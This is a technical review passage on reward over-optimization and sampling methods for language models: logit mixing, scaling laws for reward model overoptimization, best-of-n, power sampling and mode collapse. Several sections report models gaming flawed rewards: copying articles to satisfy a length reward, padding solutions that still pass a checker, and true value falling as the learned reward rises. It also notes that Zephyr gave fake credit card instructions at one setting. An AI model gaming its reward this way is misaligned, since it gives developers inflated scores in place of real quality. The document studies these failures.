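The researchers also checked how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred from a pair. Mixed and retrained models scored similarly at small λ, but the gap between them grew as λ rose above 1. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the token-by-token approximation, which gets worse in extrapolation. Imperfect training may also contribute. Win rates can fail to show such a gap because they depend only on the texts that the models write.

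Mixing doubles the computation needed to generate text, so its most practical use may be to find a good penalty before retraining once. Liu and colleagues did this with Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained at β = 0.1. They varied λ from 0 to 2 and had GPT-4 score the answers to 160 questions. The score was near its peak at λ = 1 and only slightly lower at λ = 0.5. They then retrained the model at β = 0.2, the penalty corresponding to λ = 0.5. The retrained model matched the original's chat score and kept more skill at school mathematics.

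Large exponents could damage the text. When a user asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still warned the user, but it ran words together and misspelled them. In another task, PaLM 2 rewrote lists of arguments as prose, with a reward for adding no new content. It invented arguments at λ = 0.011 and was faithful at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. Copying adds no new content, so the reward encouraged it. The stray characters may have the same cause as "NetMessage", since extrapolation can favor tokens that have almost no probability under the base model. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

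### Why agreement with retraining isn't enough

In the task with the length reward, PaLM 2 also judged the quality of the summaries. Quality fell as the length reward rose in both the mixed and the retrained models. Both methods were maximizing a reward that had little to do with good summaries.

Liu and colleagues point out that a model could earn the full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right length. Training to the exact optimum wouldn't make this more likely relative to other summaries of that length, because a pass-or-fail reward leaves the relative odds of all passing texts unchanged. But the reward doesn't penalize copying, so imperfect training can still produce a model that copies.

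If a reward overrates some answers, even the exact optimum can get worse as the penalty weakens. Suppose a base model gives an ordinary answer 70% of the time, a good one 29% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but the learned reward gives them 0, 1 and 2. If q is the exact optimum for β = 1, mixing it with the base model gives these results:

| λ | Good answer | Bad answer | Average learned reward | Average true value | KL to p (nats) |
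|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 50.5% | 4.7% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 59.1% | 9.1% | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 63.2% | 16.1% | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 38.2% | 1.32 | 0.17 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 34.2% | 64.3% | 1.63 | −0.30 | 2.68 |

Perfect retraining at β = 1/4 would give exactly the last row. As λ increases, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true value peaks near λ = 1.6 and then falls below the base model's.

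The calculation behind the variance formula also explains the peak. As λ grows, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true value and the log ratio under the current mixture. At first, gains in learned reward come mainly from more good answers, so the covariance is positive. Once good answers are common, further gains come mainly from replacing them with bad ones, and the covariance turns negative.

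### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for GPT-3 models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true, or "gold", reward, because human judgments would have cost too much. After labeling 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, they trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of the labels. They then optimized language models against these learned rewards and tracked the gold reward.

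They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n, which draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the size of the reward model. By these formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the divergence at which the gain peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples (5.9 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 samples (10 nats).

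Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than the other method, both to reach the peak gold reward and to fall from it, so a limit in nats that suits one method may not suit the other. Changing the KL penalty in reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

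Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned reward can't explain the decline in true value. With such noise, the true value would keep rising, only more slowly than the learned reward. If the noise and the true value had equal variances, for example, the true value would rise half as much as the learned reward. The decline must come from a different kind of error, such as a reward model that is systematically wrong about unusual answers.

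Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods like DPO and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement learning formula fit the methods' win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fit about equally well. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't reduce over-optimization.

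The justified amount of optimization grows slowly with the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes an idealized case with normally distributed true rewards. In this case, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence in nats or of the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

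The tests used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a formula with the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is better. For the two larger models, the square root predicted significantly better. A formula with growth in direct proportion to the data fit badly, explaining 57% of the variation.

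Aouad and colleagues also replaced best-of-n with the KL-regularized optimum. For each test prompt, they drew 8,192 answers from the base model and weighted each by e^(r/β), which gives the exact optimum for a base model restricted to those answers. The peaks followed nearly the same curve. Since they trained no policy in this test, the limit on the gain must come from the learned reward. However, the test can't cover large distances, because reweighting 8,192 equally likely answers can move the distribution at most about 9 nats from the original.

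### Best-of-n with thousands of samples

Best-of-n makes any text at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, since each of the n draws produces the text with its original probability. This limits the effect of errors in the learned reward. If the reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the base model's texts, its average error on the selected texts is at most √n · ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 can grow to at most 0.5 with 100 samples. With 400 samples the limit is 1, which is already the largest possible error on this scale.

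Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n does lose about this much in some cases. Increasing n makes it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, but also that they include a badly overrated one.

Their alternative separates the two by replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster when a text becomes many times as likely as it was under the base model. The optimum under this penalty multiplies the base model's probability by a factor that rises linearly with the reward and is zero below a cutoff. Under the KL penalty, the factor rises exponentially. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, the linear factor is at most about 10, whereas the exponential one can reach about 22,000. The number of candidates needed for rejection sampling also grows linearly for the first distribution and exponentially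 for the second.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models. The table gives the lift in accuracy over the base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 samples | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
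| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the learned reward kept rising. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did at least as well as the chi-squared method, even at 8,192 samples. The comparison gave the chi-squared method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues picked its best β but didn't tune n. Many of the differences in their full results weren't statistically significant. Their experiments support choosing n carefully, or getting a better reward model, at least as much as they support replacing the KL penalty.

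Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that the true reward for a single prompt has at most one turning point as n grows, which can be a peak or a trough. The theorem also covers the KL-regularized optimum as β varies, so the true reward in the example with good and bad answers can't rise again after its peak. Developers who know the true rewards for a sample of answers can find the turning point numerically and stop there.

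To test how small an error in the learned reward can be and still matter, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt. They set the learned reward equal to the true one except among the answers with the highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen setting gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. With 50 samples, there is a 92% chance that at least one comes from the top 5%.

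### Soft best-of-n

The softer rule also draws n answers from the base model but picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/β). This is importance weighting with the base model as the generator. It avoids the errors of mixing token by token because it weights complete texts.

For the model that gets half its answers right, the exact optimum at β = 0.5 is right 88% of the time. The two selection rules compare as follows:

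| Samples | Soft best-of-n, share right | Plain best-of-n, share right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 75% |
| 4 | 81% | 94% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.9% |

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence from the optimum to the soft rule's distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Extra samples improve the approximation, and β alone sets how strongly the reward counts. Plain best-of-n, which is the limit of the soft rule as β goes to zero, moves past the optimum toward the answer with the highest reward as n grows.

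Khalaf and colleagues found that randomizing n brings hard selection close to the optimum too. Their method draws one sample plus a Poisson-distributed number of additional samples, and keeps the best. They replace each learned reward with its percentile rank among the base model's answers, which spreads the rewards evenly from 0 to 1. At the same average rank, the method then diverges from the base model by at most 0.007 nats more than the exact optimum does. Using ranks also keeps a single enormous reward from dominating, because no answer can score above 1, however much the reward model overrates it.

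### Mixtures with several rewards or models

Multi-objective decoding uses the formula for several rewards to let a user choose a balance between goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. Liu and colleagues derived the formula but tested only one reward at a time.

The choice of exponents also affects how much of one policy's error carries over to the combination. Suppose the helpfulness policy makes some text 1,000 times too likely and the harmlessness policy has no error there. Exponents of one half each average the two policies and shrink the error to a factor of about 32. Exponents of 1 each, with −1 for the base model, add up the policies' full effects and leave the error at 1,000.

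Wang and colleagues instead fit the exponents to labeled examples. Their "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" adds up each language model's log-probability and each reward model's reward, using weights that can be any real numbers. To choose the weights, they sample answers to a small set of problems, check which are right, and adjust the weights step by step to raise the average share of right answers.

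The experiment on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, used the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each answer was a single letter, so the researchers could compute the mixture exactly. They paired the model with an artificial reward whose accuracy they controlled. They fitted the two exponents on 200 questions and tested them on the other 4,041.

LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely one. With an accurate reward, the base model's fitted exponent was close to zero, so the reward mostly determined the mixture's answers. At middling accuracies the base model's exponent was larger. When the reward picked the right answer less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing, the reward's fitted exponent became negative and the mixture's accuracy rose again. A reliably wrong reward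 is still informative, since on a question with two options the right answer is always the one it doesn't pick. When Wang and colleagues required the reward's exponent to be non-negative, the fit gave such a reward no weight.

The GSM8K experiment combined four small language models. One of them generated up to 200 candidate solutions to each problem, and all four scored the candidates by average log-probability per token. These were the fitted weights:

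| Model that generated candidates | Its accuracy alone | Gemma 3 weight | Qwen2 weight | Qwen3 weight | Phi-3.5 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | −0.04 | 2.6 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | −9.4 | −2.4 | 1.9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | −3.6 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 81.5% | 4.7 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

The largest weights are less extreme than they look because they apply to averages per token. For a solution of 100 tokens, a weight of 35 is equivalent to an exponent of 0.35 on the probability of the whole text. The negative weights of the generating models are milder still, since the candidates already come from those models. For a text of the same length, Qwen2's weight of −2.4 on its own candidates gives its probability an overall exponent of about 0.97. Choosing among 200 candidates also keeps the result within 5.3 nats of the generating model,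 whatever the weights are.

On the 1,119 test problems, the pool tended to beat best-of-n with any one model's score or with the plain sum of all four scores, and it improved more steadily as the number of candidates grew. Always picking the candidate with the highest weighted score did better than sampling. When Phi-3.5 generated the candidates, every method gained only a little, and their results were within a few percentage points of one another.

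This experiment also used 200 labeled problems for fitting. The method needs these labels to determine which models' scores are reliable and whether to reverse any of them. The best-of-n baselines used no labels, so part of the pool's advantage comes from extra information. The labeled problems also came from the same test sets as the problems used for scoring, and other kinds of questions might need different weights. With 200 right-or-wrong results, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a reward that is usually wrong but not to make small adjustments to the weights.

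### Building the mixture into training

A developer can also train a model as one half of a mixture. Gan and Zhu (2026), in *Complementing reinforcement learning with SFT through logit averaging*, average the logits of a frozen model and a trainable one at each token. The frozen model has learned from worked solutions to put its answers in a required format. The mixture generates the answers during training, but the reward updates only the trainable model, with no KL penalty. The reward is 1 for a right answer in the right format and 0 otherwise.

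Averaging affects training differently from a KL penalty because the trainable model can cancel the frozen model's influence. For an equal-weight mixture to produce a distribution π, the trainable model must be proportional to π² divided by the frozen model's distribution, which is the extrapolation from the frozen model past π with λ = 2. The mixture can therefore move as far from the frozen model as the reward favors. Averaging changes where training starts and which answers the model samples, but unlike a KL penalty, it leaves the optimum, and so the best achievable reward, unchanged.

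Gan and Zhu trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The baseline was GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question. In all nine combinations of model and question set, the equal-weight mixture was about as accurate as the baseline or more accurate.

They suggest that the penalty holds the baseline too close to the frozen model's mistakes. The exact optimum gives little support to this explanation, because at β = 0.01 it multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^100, so the penalty hardly restrains it. The baseline and the mixture also differed in more than the penalty, because the baseline started from the model that had learned the format, while the trainable half of the mixture started from the original Qwen model.

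Further tests suggest that the mixture helps mainly with the format. GRPO without a penalty also did worse than the mixture, even though it started from the model that had learned the format, which suggests that it forgot some of the format during training. When Gan and Zhu used the original Qwen model as the frozen half, the mixture started much lower and never quite caught up. After training, the frozen model was better at the format in eight of the nine combinations, and the trained model gave more right answers in eight. Only one of the two models was right on 22% to 38% of the problems.

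Averaging logits also helped more than averaging probabilities. Before any reinforcement learning, Gan and Zhu mixed the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the frozen model at different weights and tested the mixtures on 500 problems. The best geometric mixture solved 55.6% and the best arithmetic mixture 50.6%, compared with 39.8% for the frozen model. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model with each kind of mixture, the geometric version began about 11 points ahead and stayed 2 to 5 points ahead for the rest of training.

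## Experiments on sharpening and loss of variety

A developer can also sharpen a model without a second model or an outside reward. Raising the base model's distribution over whole texts to a power α above 1 gives the KL-regularized optimum when the reward is the model's own log-probability and β is 1/(α−1). Most experiments use α = 4, so β = 1/3. This can raise accuracy without checking whether answers are right, because on many tests a model's more likely texts are right more often. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning on checkable problems also largely sharpens the base model.

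### The sharpening account of reinforcement learning

Karan and Du cite studies in which models trained with reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models on the first try, but fewer when both are given enough tries. One of these studies, by Yue and colleagues, also found that the base model already gives high probability to most of the trained model's answers. On this account, training makes existing solutions more likely and teaches few new ones.

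In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) mention two results that support the same conclusion. One team improved mathematical reasoning with rewards that had a weak or even negative correlation with correctness, and another got most of the usual gain from a single training example. A model can hardly learn much new mathematics from rewards with so little information.

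However, raising a distribution to a power is different from rewarding right answers. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, a common right answer A 38% of the time and a rare right answer B 2% of the time. The reward is 1 for either right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

| Distribution | Wrong answer | Right answer A | Right answer B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 38% | 2% | 19 |
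| Optimum for the reward, β = 1 | 35.6% | 61.2% | 3.2% | 19 |
| Optimum for the reward, β = 0.1 | 0.007% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 19 |
| Base model to the power 2 | 71.3% | 28.6% | 0.08% | 361 |
| Base model to the power 4 | 86.1% | 13.9% | 0.0001% | about 130,000 |

When the base model prefers a wrong answer, the reward still makes right answers more likely, but raising the model's distribution to a power makes the wrong answer even more likely. Sharpening can therefore replace the reward only on problems where the base model already favors right answers.

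The exact optimum also can't explain why base models solve more problems than trained models over many attempts. The optimum raises the chance of success on every problem that the base model ever solves, so it raises pass@k for every k. Raising the base model's distribution to a power can lower pass@k. In the example, a power of α = 4 lowers the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds from 99.4% to 78%. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its base over many attempts, either training missed the optimum or the training didn't carry over to the test problems. In that respect, the trained model behaves more like a sharpened model than like the optimum for its reward.

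### Power sampling compared with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du sampled from the fourth power of three models with the Metropolis–Hastings method, and compared the results with the same models after GRPO training on competition mathematics. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems used earlier to test guidance. These are the percentages of single answers that were right:

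| Test and model | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

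Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on the mathematics problems for both Qwen models, and beat it on programming problems, which were not part of GRPO's training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored higher for the Qwen models, while power sampling scored half a point higher for Phi. Lowering the temperature at each token, which adds almost no computation, gave 63% to 77% of power sampling's improvement on MATH500.

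The 60-point lead on HumanEval with Phi needs two qualifications. GRPO had made Phi worse than its base model on this benchmark, which the sharpening account doesn't predict. The base model's score of 21.3% is also well below the 51.8% that Azizi and colleagues measured for the same model and the 40.5% that Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) measured in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*. These differences probably come from the prompts and the rules for extracting answers, so improvements over a base model are hard to compare between papers.

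Karan and Du found that α = 4 worked best on MATH500, but accuracy was fairly stable for any α of 2 or more.

### Faster samplers

In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) avoided repeated revision by looking ahead. At each step, their program samples eight continuations of each of the eight most likely candidates and uses the continuations' probabilities to estimate the continuation factor. A statistical correction for the small number of samples raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points.

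Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, kept Metropolis–Hastings but used it only where the model is uncertain. They skip blocks of text in which every next-token distribution has low entropy, and start most revisions just before an uncertain token. Azizi and colleagues used the particle method. The table compares the three methods on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where Metropolis–Hastings scored 74.8%:

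| Sampler | Accuracy | Speed relative to Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead (Ji and colleagues) | 75.8% | about 11 times |
| Particles (Azizi and colleagues) | 76.1% | about 12 times |
| Revising uncertain blocks (Guo and colleagues) | 75.4% | 3.5 to 8.5 times |

The accuracy gains are three to seven problems out of 500, so the speed matters more. Guo and colleagues' figure is also the best result from four entropy thresholds. When they repeated the test with eight random seeds, the gain on MATH500 was statistically significant, but there was no clear change on HumanEval or GPQA. Their largest speedup was 12.6 times, on HumanEval.

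Simpler methods were sometimes better. On the same MATH500 test, Ji and colleagues also took a majority vote over 16 ordinary answers, which scored 78.9%, higher than all three samplers and slightly higher than GRPO.

Zhou and colleagues tried to choose better points from which to revise a solution. A long solution contains a few decisions, such as which proof strategy to use, and many tokens that only carry them out. If the decision comes early, a random revision point rarely precedes it. Their program therefore favors points where the entropy of the next token suddenly rises. To check this, they regenerated solutions 16 times from different points. After the largest rises in entropy, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% after the smallest. In their own runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, favoring points where entropy rises increased MATH500 accuracy from 73.1% to 79.0%.

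### Sampling or searching for likely texts

Talwar and colleagues argue that these samplers don't come close to the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. In their view, the samplers succeed because they search for texts with high probability, and the exponent hardly matters.

This happens because long continuations of the same text can differ by tens or hundreds of nats in log-probability. Looking ahead averages the continuations' probabilities raised to the power α−1. If the most probable continuation is 20 nats ahead of the next one, it counts e^10 (about 22,000) times as much at α = 1.5 and e^60 times as much at α = 4, so it dominates the average at both values.

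Talwar and colleagues compared Metropolis–Hastings, run for 400 revisions, with a greedy hill climber that omits the acceptance rule's correction for how readily the program generates each text. As α rose, the sampler behaved increasingly like the hill climber, accepting almost only more likely texts and then getting stuck.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correct sampler would also rarely leave the most likely texts if the target were very sharp. Karan and Du generate revisions at temperature 1/α, so with the correction, acceptance depends only on the sums used to rescale the probabilities at each token. The correction is therefore essential to their method, even if it often accepts and rejects the same revisions as the hill climber.

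The evidence about particles is more direct. With 64 particles at α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens after each resampling, and the final texts came from only six distinct beginnings. On one MATH500 problem, the particles' log-probabilities were in the same narrow range at α = 1.5, 2 and 4.

Talwar and colleagues then replaced the weights with plain selection. Their program writes 16 texts at temperature 0.25, and every 64 tokens it keeps the four most likely and copies them. They also fine-tuned models toward the power distribution itself, using the log-probability as the reward and raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4. The fine-tuned model starts from token-level sharpening, so it has to learn only the continuation factor. These are the percentages right on MATH500:

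| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Particles | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-n by average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Repeated selection | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning toward the power | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Repeated selection came within a point of the particle method for every model, but did 1.5 to 3.2 points worse on GPQA, where ordinary best-of-n slightly outperformed the particles. Fine-tuning helped the instruction-tuned Qwen model most, including on GPQA, where it scored 41.0% against 35.9% for ordinary sampling. It helped Phi less than the particles did. A closer match to the power distribution therefore doesn't reliably improve scores.

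Some results from the other papers favor power sampling. Zhou and colleagues compared their sampler with best-of-n at the same number of generated tokens. Their sampler did better in all six tests when best-of-n used ordinary samples, and in five when it used low-temperature samples. But they didn't test repeated selection, the simple method whose results came closest to those of the particle method.

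Ji and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on α, with values of 4 or 5 doing better than 8. But α also sets how strongly their method sharpens each token, so the effect need not come from the whole-text correction, and the result does not necessarily contradict the claim that the exponent hardly matters. The gains from selecting likely texts are well established, but it is still uncertain whether targeting one particular power helps.

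### Short answers and stronger models

Fine-tuning the Qwen base model failed because its answers became extremely short. The exact power distribution explains this. Suppose a model gives an empty answer once in 1,000 tries and otherwise writes one of e^90 equally likely answers, the variety of a 300-token text with 0.3 nats of entropy per token. Each full answer is so improbable that at power α = 1.5 the empty answer becomes about 10^15 times as likely as all the others together. The empty answer has most of the probability at any α above about 1.08.

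An approximate sampler avoids this problem if it never produces the empty answer. In Karan and Du's experiments, answers averaged 679 tokens with power sampling and 600 with the base model. Talwar and colleagues suggest that chat training protects a model from the problem by making some answer lengths much more likely than others.

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found another length problem in the implementation of earlier Metropolis–Hastings samplers. These samplers regenerate a text only up to its current end. If a revision ends early, later revisions can't make the text longer again, so the sampler doesn't converge to the correct distribution. Allowing every revision to run to the same maximum length fixes this.

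They also ran several copies of the sampler at different powers. Copies at low powers explore different solutions, and neighboring copies sometimes swap texts. A swap that gives the likelier text to the copy with the higher power always goes ahead, and the reverse swap happens with a probability that keeps each copy's target unchanged. These are the percentages right for Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than those above:

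| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024–25 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 83.9 | 55.8 | 72.7 | 48.1 |
| Earlier power sampling | 82.2 | 57.6 | 73.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 86.4 | 53.0 | 74.0 | 54.1 |
| One copy, same computation as several | 85.6 | 59.1 | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| Several copies with swaps | 88.0 | 60.1 | 78.3 | 58.4 |

In these experiments, the earlier power sampling method lowered accuracy on MATH500. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it did worse than ordinary sampling on most of the tests, so its large gains on older base models don't automatically carry over. Swapping between copies did better than running a single copy with the same total computation, although the three-point difference on AIME, a mathematics competition, is only about two problems. These results are consistent with both sides of the dispute, because swapping improves both the search for likely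 texts and the approximation to a power of the model's distribution.

### Variety over repeated answers

Karan and Du found that power sampling solved more MATH500 problems than GRPO whenever a model had more than one attempt, and that it matched the base model over many attempts. Azizi and colleagues measured solve rates of about 98% after 16 attempts for both power samplers and about 90% for GRPO, which had stopped improving after seven or eight attempts.

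Ji and colleagues measured how often final answers repeated among eight attempts at each of 100 problems. The rate was 58.3% at low temperature, 62.5% with their sampler and 83.3% with GRPO. More accurate methods repeat the right answer more often, but GRPO was less than three percentage points more accurate than their sampler on MATH500, so accuracy explains little of the difference between the two.

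Sampling from a fourth power keeps a surprising amount of variety, given that the exact distribution would magnify every difference in probability. Incomplete convergence may explain this, because independent runs can settle on different likely solutions and together cover more than the exact distribution would. Pass@k did fall as α rose for the fine-tuned models of Talwar and colleagues, which come closer to the target distribution.

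Particles from one run are much less varied than answers from separate runs. Talwar and colleagues report poor pass@k for the particle method because they counted the particles of a single run, while Azizi and colleagues drew independent samples. A user who wants several different solutions needs separate runs, each of which takes additional compute.

### Why the reward itself can favor few answers

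Even with perfect training, an objective may have an optimum with little variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove this by comparing the odds of two answers y₁ and y₂ under the optimum:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( p(y₁) / p(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and β disappears. In the example with two right answers, A stays 19 times as likely as B however small β is. Removing the wrong answer raises B from 2% to at most 5%, so ten answers sampled from the optimum still have a 60% chance of not including B. More exploration during training doesn't change this, because B's low share is part of the optimum.

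If the rewards differ, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. If the base model rates two answers as equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer become e^100 to 1, or about 10^43 to 1. Nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward, even if the difference is only noise in a reward model.

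A rare answer can become more likely than a common one if its reward is high enough. The two are equally likely when the reward difference equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under p. In one simulation, the rewards were 0.75 and 1 and the log-probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95, so the preference should switch at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The trained policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

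GX-Chen and colleagues show that penalizing KL(p‖π) instead of KL(π‖p) gives an optimum that multiplies p by β/(Λ − r), where Λ is the constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards still leave the base odds unchanged, so changing the direction of the penalty doesn't make B any more likely relative to A. Many people expect otherwise, because KL(p‖π) penalizes lost variety more heavily.

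With equal rewards, however, the optimum keeps all the variety that the base model had among right answers. The theorem explains why training doesn't spread probability more evenly over right answers, but not why a trained model's right answers would be less varied than the base model's. That loss must have another cause, such as training that doesn't reach the optimum.

### A reward that makes good answers equally likely

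GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward. A developer chooses a threshold for a good answer and takes the good answer z that the base model finds most likely. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards. Every good answer y gets

r(z) + β · ( log p(z) − log p(y) )

The extra reward exactly cancels the base model's preference, so all good answers have the same probability under the new optimum. In the example with β = 0.1, A keeps its reward of 1 and B gets 1.29. Each then has a probability of almost exactly 50%, and ten sampled answers have a 99.9% chance of including B.

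The change takes two lines of code and needs no separate measure of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues report that it improved both the quality and the variety of outputs from language models and from models that generate molecules. It worked with either direction of the KL penalty, in cases where both directions failed with the original reward.

The exact optimum over all possible texts would be undesirable, though. A checker that tests only the final result can pass both a clear solution and the same solution padded with nonsense. The modified reward makes them equally likely, and there are far more padded versions than clear ones. In practice, the method adjusts rewards within batches of sampled answers, and a policy that starts from the base model rarely samples padded ones. The method therefore depends on a good checker and on training that doesn't reach the optimum over all texts.

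### Training a model on its own outputs

In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs, and the effect on variety depends on how the developer selects them. If training is exact, learning from ordinary samples leaves the model unchanged. Learning only from right answers gives the base model restricted to those answers, so if right answer A was 19 times as likely as right answer B, it still is. Learning from a sharpened version of the model's distribution raises that distribution to a power, and repeated rounds multiply the powers. For example, four rounds with a power of 1.5 give a total power of about 5.

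Talwar and colleagues tested one such case by fine-tuning a model with the original model's log-probability as the only reward. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, α = 1.5 raised pass@k above the original model's when k was large, while larger powers lowered it. They conclude that mild sharpening makes the model more likely to write solutions that it can produce but rarely does.

Two kinds of problems show how this can happen. Suppose a model gives one right answer 1% of the time and spreads the other 99% evenly over 990 wrong answers. Raising the distribution to the power 1.5 increases the right answer's probability to 3.1% and the chance of success in ten attempts from 10% to 27%. In the earlier example, where one wrong answer has 60% of the probability, the same power lowers the chance of success in ten attempts only from 99.4% to 98.4%. A power of 4 would nearly guarantee success in ten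 attempts on the first problem but reduce the chance to 78% on the second. The best power therefore depends on how often the model's most likely answer is wrong.
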